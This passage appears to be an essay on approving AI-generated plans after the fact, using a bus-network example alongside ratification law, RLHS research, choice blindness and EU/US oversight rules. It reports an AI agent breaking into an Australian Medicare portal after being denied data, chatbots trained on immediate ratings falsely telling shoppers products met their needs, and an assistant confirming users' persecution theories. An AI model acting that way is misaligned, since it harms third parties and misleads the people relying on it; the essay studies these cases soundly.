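Urgency is the least controversial reason to seek endorsement after a plan has been carried out. If a flood closes a road at 5 a.m., the planning system may have to send bus line B down another street before anyone can ask the people who live there. They can object later that morning, and the city can move the buses again.

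Other plans work only if the people involved don't know about them. An announced fire drill shows little about how people react to a fire, and Anthropic's planted commands would have revealed very little if the testers had known what to look for. When psychologists deceive participants for this reason, the ethics code of the American Psychological Association requires them to explain the deception as early as is feasible and to let participants withdraw their data.

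Asking first also matters less when a step is easy to undo, but many steps are only partly reversible. In a three-month trial of Plan 1 (about 62 working days), each rider on line C would lose about 26 hours, which cancelling the plan wouldn't restore.

The best argument for a trial period is that people are poor at predicting how they will feel about something they haven't tried. From January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers for crossing the boundary of the inner city, and it held a referendum in September. As the transport economist Jonas Eliasson recounts in *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014), only about a third of residents supported the charge before the trial, but about 53% of the city's voters chose to keep it. Drivers from the surrounding municipalities had also paid the charge, and several of those municipalities held their own votes, in which most people opposed it.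 Only the city's vote counted, and the charge returned in 2007.

### Ratification

In the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, approval after the fact is ratification. Suppose an employee of the transport authority orders twelve buses without permission. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, the authority can ratify the order by saying so, or by conduct such as keeping the buses and running them. The law then treats the employee as if he had been authorised all along. Ratification has several conditions:

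- The employee must have acted, or claimed to act, on the authority's behalf.
- The authority must know the material facts. If it approves the order without realising that the buses are too wide for Mill Road, the approval doesn't bind it. If it knows that it hasn't seen the specifications and approves anyway, it may have to accept the result.
- The authority must accept the whole transaction. It can't keep the buses and reject the price.
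- The approval must come in time. If the dealer has already withdrawn, the authority can't revive the deal alone.

If the authority refuses, the order doesn't bind it, and it must return the buses. The dealer can then claim damages from the employee, because someone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that he is authorized to.

An AI system can't pay damages, and the *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as an agent. If the planning system ordered the buses, the authority might have to pay for them whether or not it approved the order. Ratification is therefore only an analogy for approving an AI-generated plan, but its knowledge requirement is worth copying. A manager who approves a new network after reading only the average gain hasn't knowingly approved the loss on line C.

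Ratification also can't take away rights that outsiders acquired before it. If the manager approves Plan 1 after it starts, she takes responsibility for it, but she doesn't accept it on the riders' behalf.

The riders don't accept the plan by continuing to take the bus, either. Keeping the twelve buses counts as approval because the authority could return them, but a rider without a car has no such choice. David Hume similarly argued in 1748 that people do not consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

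### Emergency medical research

A patient in cardiac arrest can't discuss a clinical trial, and her relatives may not arrive in time. Since 1996 an American regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has let researchers enrol such patients without consent, but only if their lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental treatment offers them some prospect of direct benefit. It must also be impractical both to do the study with consent and to identify likely patients beforehand.

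The regulation makes up for the missing consent with other requirements. Before the study, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. They must also publish its plans, risks and expected benefits, and an ethics board must approve it. During the emergency, they must try to reach someone with legal authority to decide for the patient while treatment could still work. If they can't, they must try to reach a family member and ask whether that person objects to the patient taking part. As soon as feasible afterwards, they must tell the patient, or someone close to her if she still can't understand, that she is in a study and can leave it without penalty. When the study ends, they must publish its results and a description of the people who took part.

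The effect of a refusal depends on when it comes. The community's objections may lead the ethics board to reject the study or demand changes, but the community has no veto. A relative who objects in time can keep the patient out of the study. The patient can stop taking part once she recovers, but she can't undo the treatment. The Food and Drug Administration has also issued guidance telling researchers to keep the data they collected before she left.

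Removing data that participants withdraw could mislead later patients, though keeping it may seem disrespectful. Suppose a drug harms 20 of 100 people, and half of those harmed withdraw their data. The reported rate of harm would then be 10 out of 90, or 11%, instead of 20%.

Some countries use deferred consent, in which researchers later ask the patient or a relative for permission to continue and to use the data. The term is slightly misleading, because the patient cannot permit or prevent what has already happened. The American regulation more accurately calls its own procedure an exception from informed consent.

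A city could adapt this model for emergencies on its bus network by holding a public meeting each spring about what the planning system may do in a flood, and writing to the residents of each affected street after every diversion. It would need both, because the meeting would give people some influence in advance but most of those attending would never be affected, and the letters would reach affected residents too late for them to object to that diversion.

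### How outcomes change verdicts

People may judge advice very differently after seeing its results. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The raters usually judge advice before they can know whether it was good. *RLHS* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the advice is rated only after a simulation of what would happen if someone followed it.

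The paper compared the two methods on 200 people recruited online. Half used a chatbot trained with one method, and half used one trained with the other. In a simulated shop, each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. Participants could ask the chatbot about features and prices. They then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot's service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

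In the paper, each decision also received a score for its true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A participant who paid $1,000 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $800 scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
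|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they didn't show that one chatbot was much worse. On average, its users would have been better off buying nothing. Their second ratings were more spread out than their first, presumably because some had bought what they needed and others had discovered that the chatbot had misled them. Training on immediate ratings had encouraged false claims that a product met the customer's requirement.

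During training, a language model had played both the customer and the rater, so the endorsement in hindsight was simulated. This makes the method practical because developers don't have to wait for real outcomes. But the shop was an easy test, since each customer had one clear requirement, learned the truth within minutes and was the person affected by the result. *RLHS* acknowledges that longer, multi-stage processes will need more flexible simulations. The effects of Plan 1 would take months to appear, and a manager who rated it afterwards would still not be the person losing 25 minutes a day.

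Some users never learn that they were misled. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might disempower the user by distorting her beliefs, replacing her value judgements or leading her to act against her own values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate theories that people were persecuting the user. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send word for word.

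Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018% (about 270). These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

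Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was much lower where users had apparently acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own, partly because the definitions counted expressions of regret as signs of these harms.

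The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and each covered a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. Sharma and colleagues also consider that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to others. Skewed ratings also don't necessarily lead to a worse assistant. When the researchers selected answers using a preference model, a program used in place of human raters during training, the frequency of disempowering answers changed little.

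Even so, the two studies together show why later approval isn't always better informed. The shoppers changed their ratings because someone told them whether their television had 8K resolution. Nobody corrects a user who leaves a conversation believing in an imaginary conspiracy, and that user may be even more grateful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that, separately from approval fatigue, interactions people find helpful can reduce the scepticism they need to oversee a system.

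### Defending a choice one didn't make

A person who knows how a plan turned out may still be wrong about what she approved. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, or about 26% counting those who later claimed to have noticed. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

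People can also fail to notice when their stated moral opinions have been reversed. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with statements on a paper survey. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, and the experimenters asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. In later experiments on political attitudes, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that some of the resulting change lasted at least a week.

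Suppose the manager approved a draft in which line C lost 15 minutes, and the system later raised the loss to 25. If the council asks her a year later why she approved a loss of 25 minutes, she may give sincere reasons for it and believe them more firmly afterwards. The council should therefore keep a dated record of what she saw and why she approved it. This effect, called choice blindness, is probably less of a risk for riders, because the experiments used conjuring tricks and small stakes, and people notice when they start missing their connections.

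### Plans that produce their own approval

The main objection to relying on retrospective endorsement is that the plan may have caused it. Suppose 90% of riders approve of Plan 1 before it starts, and a year later the manager reports that 94% do. The rise might mean that the plan is better than some riders feared, but there are other explanations that would not count in its favor.

People may endorse a plan after it has been carried out because they have got used to it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that after choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Earlier investment also makes people persist with failing projects. Line C's riders didn't choose Plan 1, so these findings apply more directly to the manager.

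In *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing* (2016), Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton studied Gothenburg, where support for a road charge rose after it began in 2013. They found that changes in people's self-interest, or in their beliefs about what the charge did, couldn't explain the rise, and concluded that people tend to favour whatever arrangement already exists. If so, part of the later approval in Stockholm may also have come from familiarity, and a different scheme might have gained support in the same way.

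The predicted approval is therefore a poor reason to go ahead, as it was in the case of the girl who might endorse whichever bus service she grew up with. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) makes the same argument about parents who expect to be glad they left their baby's deafness untreated. She argues that they would be just as glad if they had treated it.

Approval can also rise because dissenters have left. If 400 of the 1,000 line C riders who disapprove buy cars or change jobs, 9,600 of the original riders remain and 9,000 of them approve. That is 94%, although nobody has changed their mind. If all 1,000 left, approval would be unanimous. The people who left may be the ones the plan hurt most, or the ones who could afford a car.

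New riders have a similar effect. If the faster line A attracts 2,000 people who all like the plan, approval rises to almost 95%. The city should count their benefit, but the higher approval doesn't show that anyone on line C has accepted the loss.

A plan can also win approval through luck. Suppose Plan 1 sends line A over an old bridge that has a 30% chance of closing. Each rider gains 10 minutes a day if the bridge stays open and loses 40 if it closes. The average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40, a loss of 5 minutes a day, so the plan is a bad bet. But there is a 70% chance that the bridge stays open and riders praise the manager's judgement. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey found this kind of error when they asked people to judge a surgeon's decision to operate. People rated the decision more highly if the patient lived than if he died, even though they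 knew the odds, which were the same in both cases.

The city can tell these explanations apart if it records who the riders are and what they think before the plan starts, then asks the same people a year later, including those who have left. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 objectors have left line C, and 150 of the remaining 600 have come to approve. Approval among current riders has risen from 90% to 95.3%. If those who left still object, approval among the original 10,000 riders is only 91.5%. Of the 5.3-point rise, 1.5 points come from people changing their minds and 3.8 from objectors leaving.

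The council can then ask the 150 people why they changed their minds. Some may have found that the new buses are more reliable, which is a good reason. Others may have given up an evening class they can no longer reach and stopped thinking about it. To account for luck, the council should ask whether the decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, and look up the bridge's inspection report.

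The wording of the survey also matters. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people preferred a medical treatment when told its survival rate rather than its death rate, though the two figures meant the same thing. Asking people "Do you want to keep your faster buses?" would produce a different result from asking them about the 25 minutes.

### Endorsement by earlier and later values

If a plan can change people's values, one safeguard is to require approval from both sides of the change. Let V₀ stand for a person's values before the plan and V₁ for her values afterwards. The plan passes if

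V₀(x) > V₀(b) and V₁(x) > V₁(b).

Here x is the plan and b is the baseline. Both judgements should be based on the same facts about what the plan does, so that correcting a factual mistake doesn't look like a change in values. Chance events should also be weighted by how likely they were at the time, so that luck doesn't affect the judgements.

| Values before | Values after | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
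| Approve | Approve | A line A rider wanted a shorter journey and enjoys it | Passes |
| Approve | Reject | A line A rider wanted more time at work, then came to miss the evening conversations on the old, slow bus | Fails |
| Reject | Approve | A line C rider hated losing her evening class, but has stopped caring about it | Fails |
| Reject | Reject | A nurse on line C is late for every shift | Fails |

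The third case is the reason for the test. A survey taken after the plan was carried out would count the rider as a supporter, even though she lost something important by the values she held before. For the same reason, the city couldn't justify Plan 1 by waiting until everyone on line C had lowered their expectations.

The test is too strict when the earlier values were the problem. Someone with an addiction may reject treatment and later be grateful for it. A rider on line A might oppose the new network because it brings people from a poorer district onto his bus, then lose his prejudice after a year of sitting next to them. It would be odd to reject the plan because of values he has since abandoned. Education often fails the test too, since part of its purpose is to give people interests they don't yet have.

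Sometimes the earlier values give no clear answer. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what becoming a parent will be like, and that parenthood may change what they care about. A couple who required clear approval from their earlier values might never have children, but they might equally have reason to regret not having them. The test favours the baseline in such cases because it requires approval under each set of values, just as a rule of unanimity among riders favours existing arrangements.

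In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a good outcome for a person whose preferences an AI system can change. They reached a similarly discouraging conclusion, that each definition either encouraged influence the person might not want or was too cautious.

One way to relax the test is to look at how the values changed. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to support changes that people endorse on reflection, that rest on sound information and that don't come from manipulation. The prejudiced rider changed his mind by meeting people, and nobody deceived him. Someone who enters treatment voluntarily has already approved of a process meant to change what she wants. If an assistant had told line C's riders only good news about the new network for a year, their approval would be worth much less.

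This helps, but the process can also produce a person's approval of it. If a system manipulates her skilfully, she may insist that she made up her own mind. Someone outside the process needs to check what the system told her and what it left out. When a change in values fails the two-sided test, such an investigation seems better than an automatic ban.

The test can also be too lenient when a change happens in small steps. A user might hand one more decision to her assistant each month and approve of every step before and after taking it, even though at the start she would have rejected the final arrangement. Any review should therefore check the arrangement against the values she held at the beginning, as well as those she held last month.

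### The Medicare portal

Affected parties can endorse a plan retrospectively only if they know something has happened. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia as part of an internal evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed much of the aftermath from emails and text messages the government released.

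| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
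| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), defence minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

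The harm may therefore have been small. But for 83 days, Services Australia couldn't judge that for itself, and its own systems hadn't detected the intrusion. It couldn't tell the agent's owner to stop, and it didn't know it needed to fix the portal. Its silence wasn't approval, because it lacked the material facts that even a principal needs to ratify an action.

OpenAI was both the agent's developer and its principal, and it didn't approve of what the agent had done, saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". As with the employee who orders buses, the principal could disown the act. But unlike the dealer waiting to be paid, the affected party didn't know there was anything to dispute.

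ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the incident after finding it to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, though some checking is reasonable because a false alarm wastes time and a vague one may cause panic. Services Australia took only five days after the email to confirm the vulnerability, even though nobody there noticed the message for nearly 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also called that way of notifying the agency unacceptable.

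Even in September, the public could judge only the version of events that OpenAI and the government chose to give. A fuller timeline came out on 23 November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of correspondence at a senator's request.

The riders on line C would notice immediately that their journeys had become longer, but they might not know that the planning system had also produced Plan 2, which would have saved them a minute a day. A rider who thinks that Plan 1 was the only alternative to closing her line may sincerely approve of it a year later, then change her mind when she sees Plan 2. A legal right to an explanation wouldn't help her unless she knew there was a decision to ask about. If the council wants her verdict to mean anything, it has to send her the rejected plans along with the survey.

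## What the law grants to overseers and affected people

Laws on AI seldom mention plans. They regulate the systems that produce plans and the decisions people base on those plans. They give each party some combination of the power to stop a system, notice, a hearing, an explanation or a veto. Overseers mostly get the power to stop a system, while affected people mostly get notice and explanations. A council that sends riders the rejected plans is probably doing more than the law requires.

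The European Union has some of the most detailed rules. The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, mainly where the product's safety depends on the AI. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018, whether or not AI is involved.

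In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86 but simplified the paperwork for Article 27.

| AI Act | Who benefits | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Overseers | Means to understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
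| Article 26 | Overseers, workers, people the system helps to decide about | Training and authority for overseers, notice for the others | The same dates |
| Article 27 | Affected groups, indirectly | An assessment of effects on their fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | A person who is the subject of a decision | An explanation | 2 August 2026, at least formally |

High-risk systems already in use when the new dates arrive are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If a city buys such a system in November 2027, the people it affects might wait almost three years for these protections.

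### The power to stop

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the current text, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

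These rules let the overseer block an AI system's actions, but they don't generally require anyone to approve them first. A deployer could comply while the system acts all day without approval, provided a competent person is watching and able to intervene. The oversight is also meant only to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bus journey that takes 25 minutes longer may not threaten any of them.

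The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station camera with a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If the two work independently, both will confirm only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always follows it, both will confirm 30%, so requiring separate checks matters as much as requiring two checkers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, draws a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says two people who judge in parallel are less likely to influence each other, while a second person who reviews the first one's decision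 has more opportunity to reflect on it.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match by these authorities can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exemption may remove the second check where an error would do the most harm.

### When oversight is merely formal

A stop button doesn't ensure that an overseer will use it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their work. The EDPS paper, which doesn't claim to interpret the law, calls oversight meaningful only if the human's involvement improves decisions instead of being a formality. It adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

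Poland's employment service did not meet the third condition. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes.

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed the fourth. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when they differed. The EDPS says staff had the power and the understanding to overrule the system, but management set targets for the number of notices, so many employees processed them without proper review.

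This fourth condition matters most to affected third parties. In an EU study that the paper describes, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some advised by a fair AI system and others by a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the biased advice, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

The paper's remedies include outside audits, planted errors, and ways for affected people to report mistakes and appeal. It also suggests public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use, and recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's advice. Spanish police, for example, followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. That could mean that the algorithm is good or that the police don't question it, and under the presumption the organisation would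 have to show which.

Regulators will find it hard to tell effective oversight from oversight that is only formal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet set clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button works and that the overseer attended a course, but it is much harder to establish whether the overseer "remains aware", as Article 14 puts it, of her tendency to trust the system.

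### Notice, and being asked

The law grants affected people less than it grants overseers. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires that they be told about certain uses of AI but gives them no right to refuse. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people.

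Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must describe which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain, and then notify the regulator of the results. To save work, the Omnibus lets deployers refer to an existing data protection assessment and tells the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire. Deployers can complete all of this without speaking to anyone in the affected groups. The Act's preamble encourages them to involve those groups' representatives, but Article 27 doesn't require it.

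The GDPR goes slightly further. An organisation must assess any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people, and Article 35(9) requires it to seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate". European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that an organisation should record its reasons if it doesn't seek these views, or if its decision goes against them. This is close to a right to be heard, but the organisation decides when asking is appropriate, and the consultation concerns only the use of the data. The transport authority might ask riders whether it may analyse their ticket records, but not ask them about the timetable it wants to produce from those records.

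### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

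This is a veto only over how the decision is made, because a human can review the same application and reject it again.

For years, organisations could argue that Article 22 didn't apply if a person took the final step. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for an applicant, known in the case as OQ, and a lender had then refused OQ a loan. The reasoning went as follows:

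1. SCHUFA said that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision.
2. The German court that referred the case observed that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost every case.
3. If only the refusal counted as a decision, OQ would fall into a gap. The lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made.
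4. Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. The ruling didn't ban credit scoring, because an exception may apply, and it did not define "strongly". But an organisation can't count on avoiding Article 22 by adding a person who nearly always accepts the system's answer. The EDPS presumption follows the same logic.

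The text of the GDPR may change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a wider package. Legislators were still negotiating them after the AI rules had passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Explanations

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if a human made the decision.

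The Omnibus postponed parts of Chapter III, but Article 86 belongs to Chapter IX, so the right it grants has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The right covers only high-risk systems, however, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The right probably has little practical use before then, although a court might see it differently.

The GDPR already provides something similar for automated decisions. In a February 2025 ruling about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show those secrets to a regulator or a court, which weighs her interest against the company's.

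An explanation can help someone find an error or decide whether to appeal, but it comes after the decision. It also covers only that decision, so it may not mention alternatives the organisation rejected.

### Dismissal by software in California

American rules vary by state. In California, SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss people, and requires a human to review the case if they rely on it primarily, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it the first law of its kind in the country.

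According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, the human reviewer had to investigate independently, using evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer couldn't corroborate the system's output, or found it misleading, the employer couldn't use it. This is stricter than asking a manager to look at a score and click "approve", because the reviewer needs separate grounds for the dismissal.

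According to the official digest of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer who relied primarily on a system must notify the employee in writing after using it. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system primarily relied on.

Earlier drafts offered workers more protection. The governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) reports that he objected to a duty to notify workers in advance. The 2026 bill dropped that duty. The bill's digests show that legislators then replaced a copy of the worker's last 12 months of data with a description, removed "deactivation" (cutting a gig worker off from an app), and deleted a worker's right to sue for damages. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a union can waive its provisions in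 a collective agreement.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer unlawfully dismissed 20 drivers and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $10,000, quite possibly less than 20 proper investigations would cost. Courts can also order other relief, which adds to the deterrent. But an unlawfully dismissed worker still depends on an official to take up her case.

### Consent that a community can refuse

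When a decision affects their lands, Indigenous peoples claim a standard of free, prior and informed consent, which requires much more than notice or an explanation. "Free" rules out threats and bribes, "prior" means before the authorities approve a project, with enough time for the community to discuss it in its own way, and "informed" means that the community knows what the project will do. By this standard, line C riders' consent to Plan 1 would not be free if it were given under a threat to close the line, or prior if the city held the hearing after printing the timetables.

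Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, states are to consult Indigenous peoples, through institutions those peoples choose, "in order to obtain" their consent to laws and projects that affect them. Relocating a community or storing hazardous materials on its land requires the community's consent, not just consultation. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, but some countries, including Canada, have passed laws to implement it.

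Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. On one reading, "in order to obtain" requires a state to seek consent in good faith but lets it go ahead without consent. On the other, the state must have consent, because a community that can't refuse has only been consulted. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a middle position in 2009. He denied that the declaration gives a general veto, but argued that a significant, direct effect on a people creates a strong presumption against proceeding without its consent, which in some cases becomes a prohibition.

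Courts have also made the need for consent depend on the circumstances. In the *Saramaka* case of 2007, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required Suriname to get the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory, but only to consult them on smaller ones. Canada's Supreme Court said in 2004 that communities with unproven land claims have no veto. In 2014 it held that once a people has proved its title, the government needs either that people's consent or a justification that meets a demanding legal test.

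Opponents of a veto worry that one community could block a power line that millions of people need, or hold out for an enormous payment. Unanimity rules usually have this weakness, but Indigenous peoples have a stronger reply to the objection than bus riders would. Many governed their land before the state existed and never agreed to its authority, so their claim rests on a right to the place as well as on the harm they would suffer. For this reason, some advocates dislike the word "veto" and compare consent to a country's control over its own territory, which people don't usually describe as an interested party's veto.

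Even a clear right to refuse does not determine who speaks for the community. Elected councils of 20 First Nations signed agreements with the company behind the Coastal GasLink pipeline in British Columbia, but hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en opposed the route through their territory. The councils and the chiefs claimed different kinds of authority, and the company started work before they resolved the dispute.

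The timing of consent also matters. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that two wind farms at Fosen violated the right of Sami reindeer herders to practise their culture, and that the licences were invalid. The turbines were already running, and they were still running when the herders reached settlements in 2023 and 2024. Requiring "prior" consent is meant to prevent what happened to the herders, who won their case but had to negotiate over wind farms that already existed.

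### Who has a legal say in Plan 1

If the bus network is in an EU city, the planning system is almost certainly not high-risk. Annex III includes safety components used in managing road traffic, but under the Omnibus, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of "service efficiency" don't count as safety components. The answer would differ if a failure could endanger people, for example if the system also controlled traffic lights. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, mentioned in Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), may settle some borderline cases.

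Reclassifying the planner as part of road traffic management would give the overseer her stop button but do little for the riders. Articles 27 and 86 both exclude that category, so the riders would get neither an assessment nor an explanation.

The GDPR doesn't fill the gap, because Plan 1 isn't a decision about any particular rider, even if the manager "draws strongly" on the system's proposal. Line C's riders lose time because of where they live and work, and the city didn't need to evaluate them individually to cause that.

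By comparison, if a system scores a disabled resident's application for the city's door-to-door transport service and an official nearly always follows the score, she can already rely on Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling. The system probably also falls under Annex III, which covers access to essential public services.

| Party | What these EU laws give her |
|---|---|
| Transport manager | Nothing she needs, since her job already lets her reject Plan 1 |
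| Line C rider | No say in the timetable, and perhaps a consultation about her ticket data |
| Commuter from the next town | The same as other riders on line C |
| Driver | Notice, and perhaps an explanation, if the system allocates shifts using individual behaviour or traits |
| Resident of Mill Road | No say |
| Taxpayer | No say |
| Person in the next town who would ride if there were a bus | No say |
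| Applicant for door-to-door transport | A human decision, a chance to contest it and an explanation |

The California law wouldn't help a driver either, because being given a worse shift is not discipline or dismissal. Line C's riders couldn't claim a right to free, prior and informed consent, since they aren't a people with their own territory and institutions. If the new depot were on Indigenous land, the community there might be able to stop that part of the plan, even though each of its members would lose less time than a rider on line C.

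So one applicant who is refused a taxi has stronger rights than 1,000 people who each lose about 104 hours a year. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently. An individual decision can rest on a mistake about the applicant that she is well placed to correct, whereas a bus network is a general policy, which people normally influence through elections. But line C's riders are a tenth of all riders and a much smaller share of the city's voters, and the commuter can't vote there at all.

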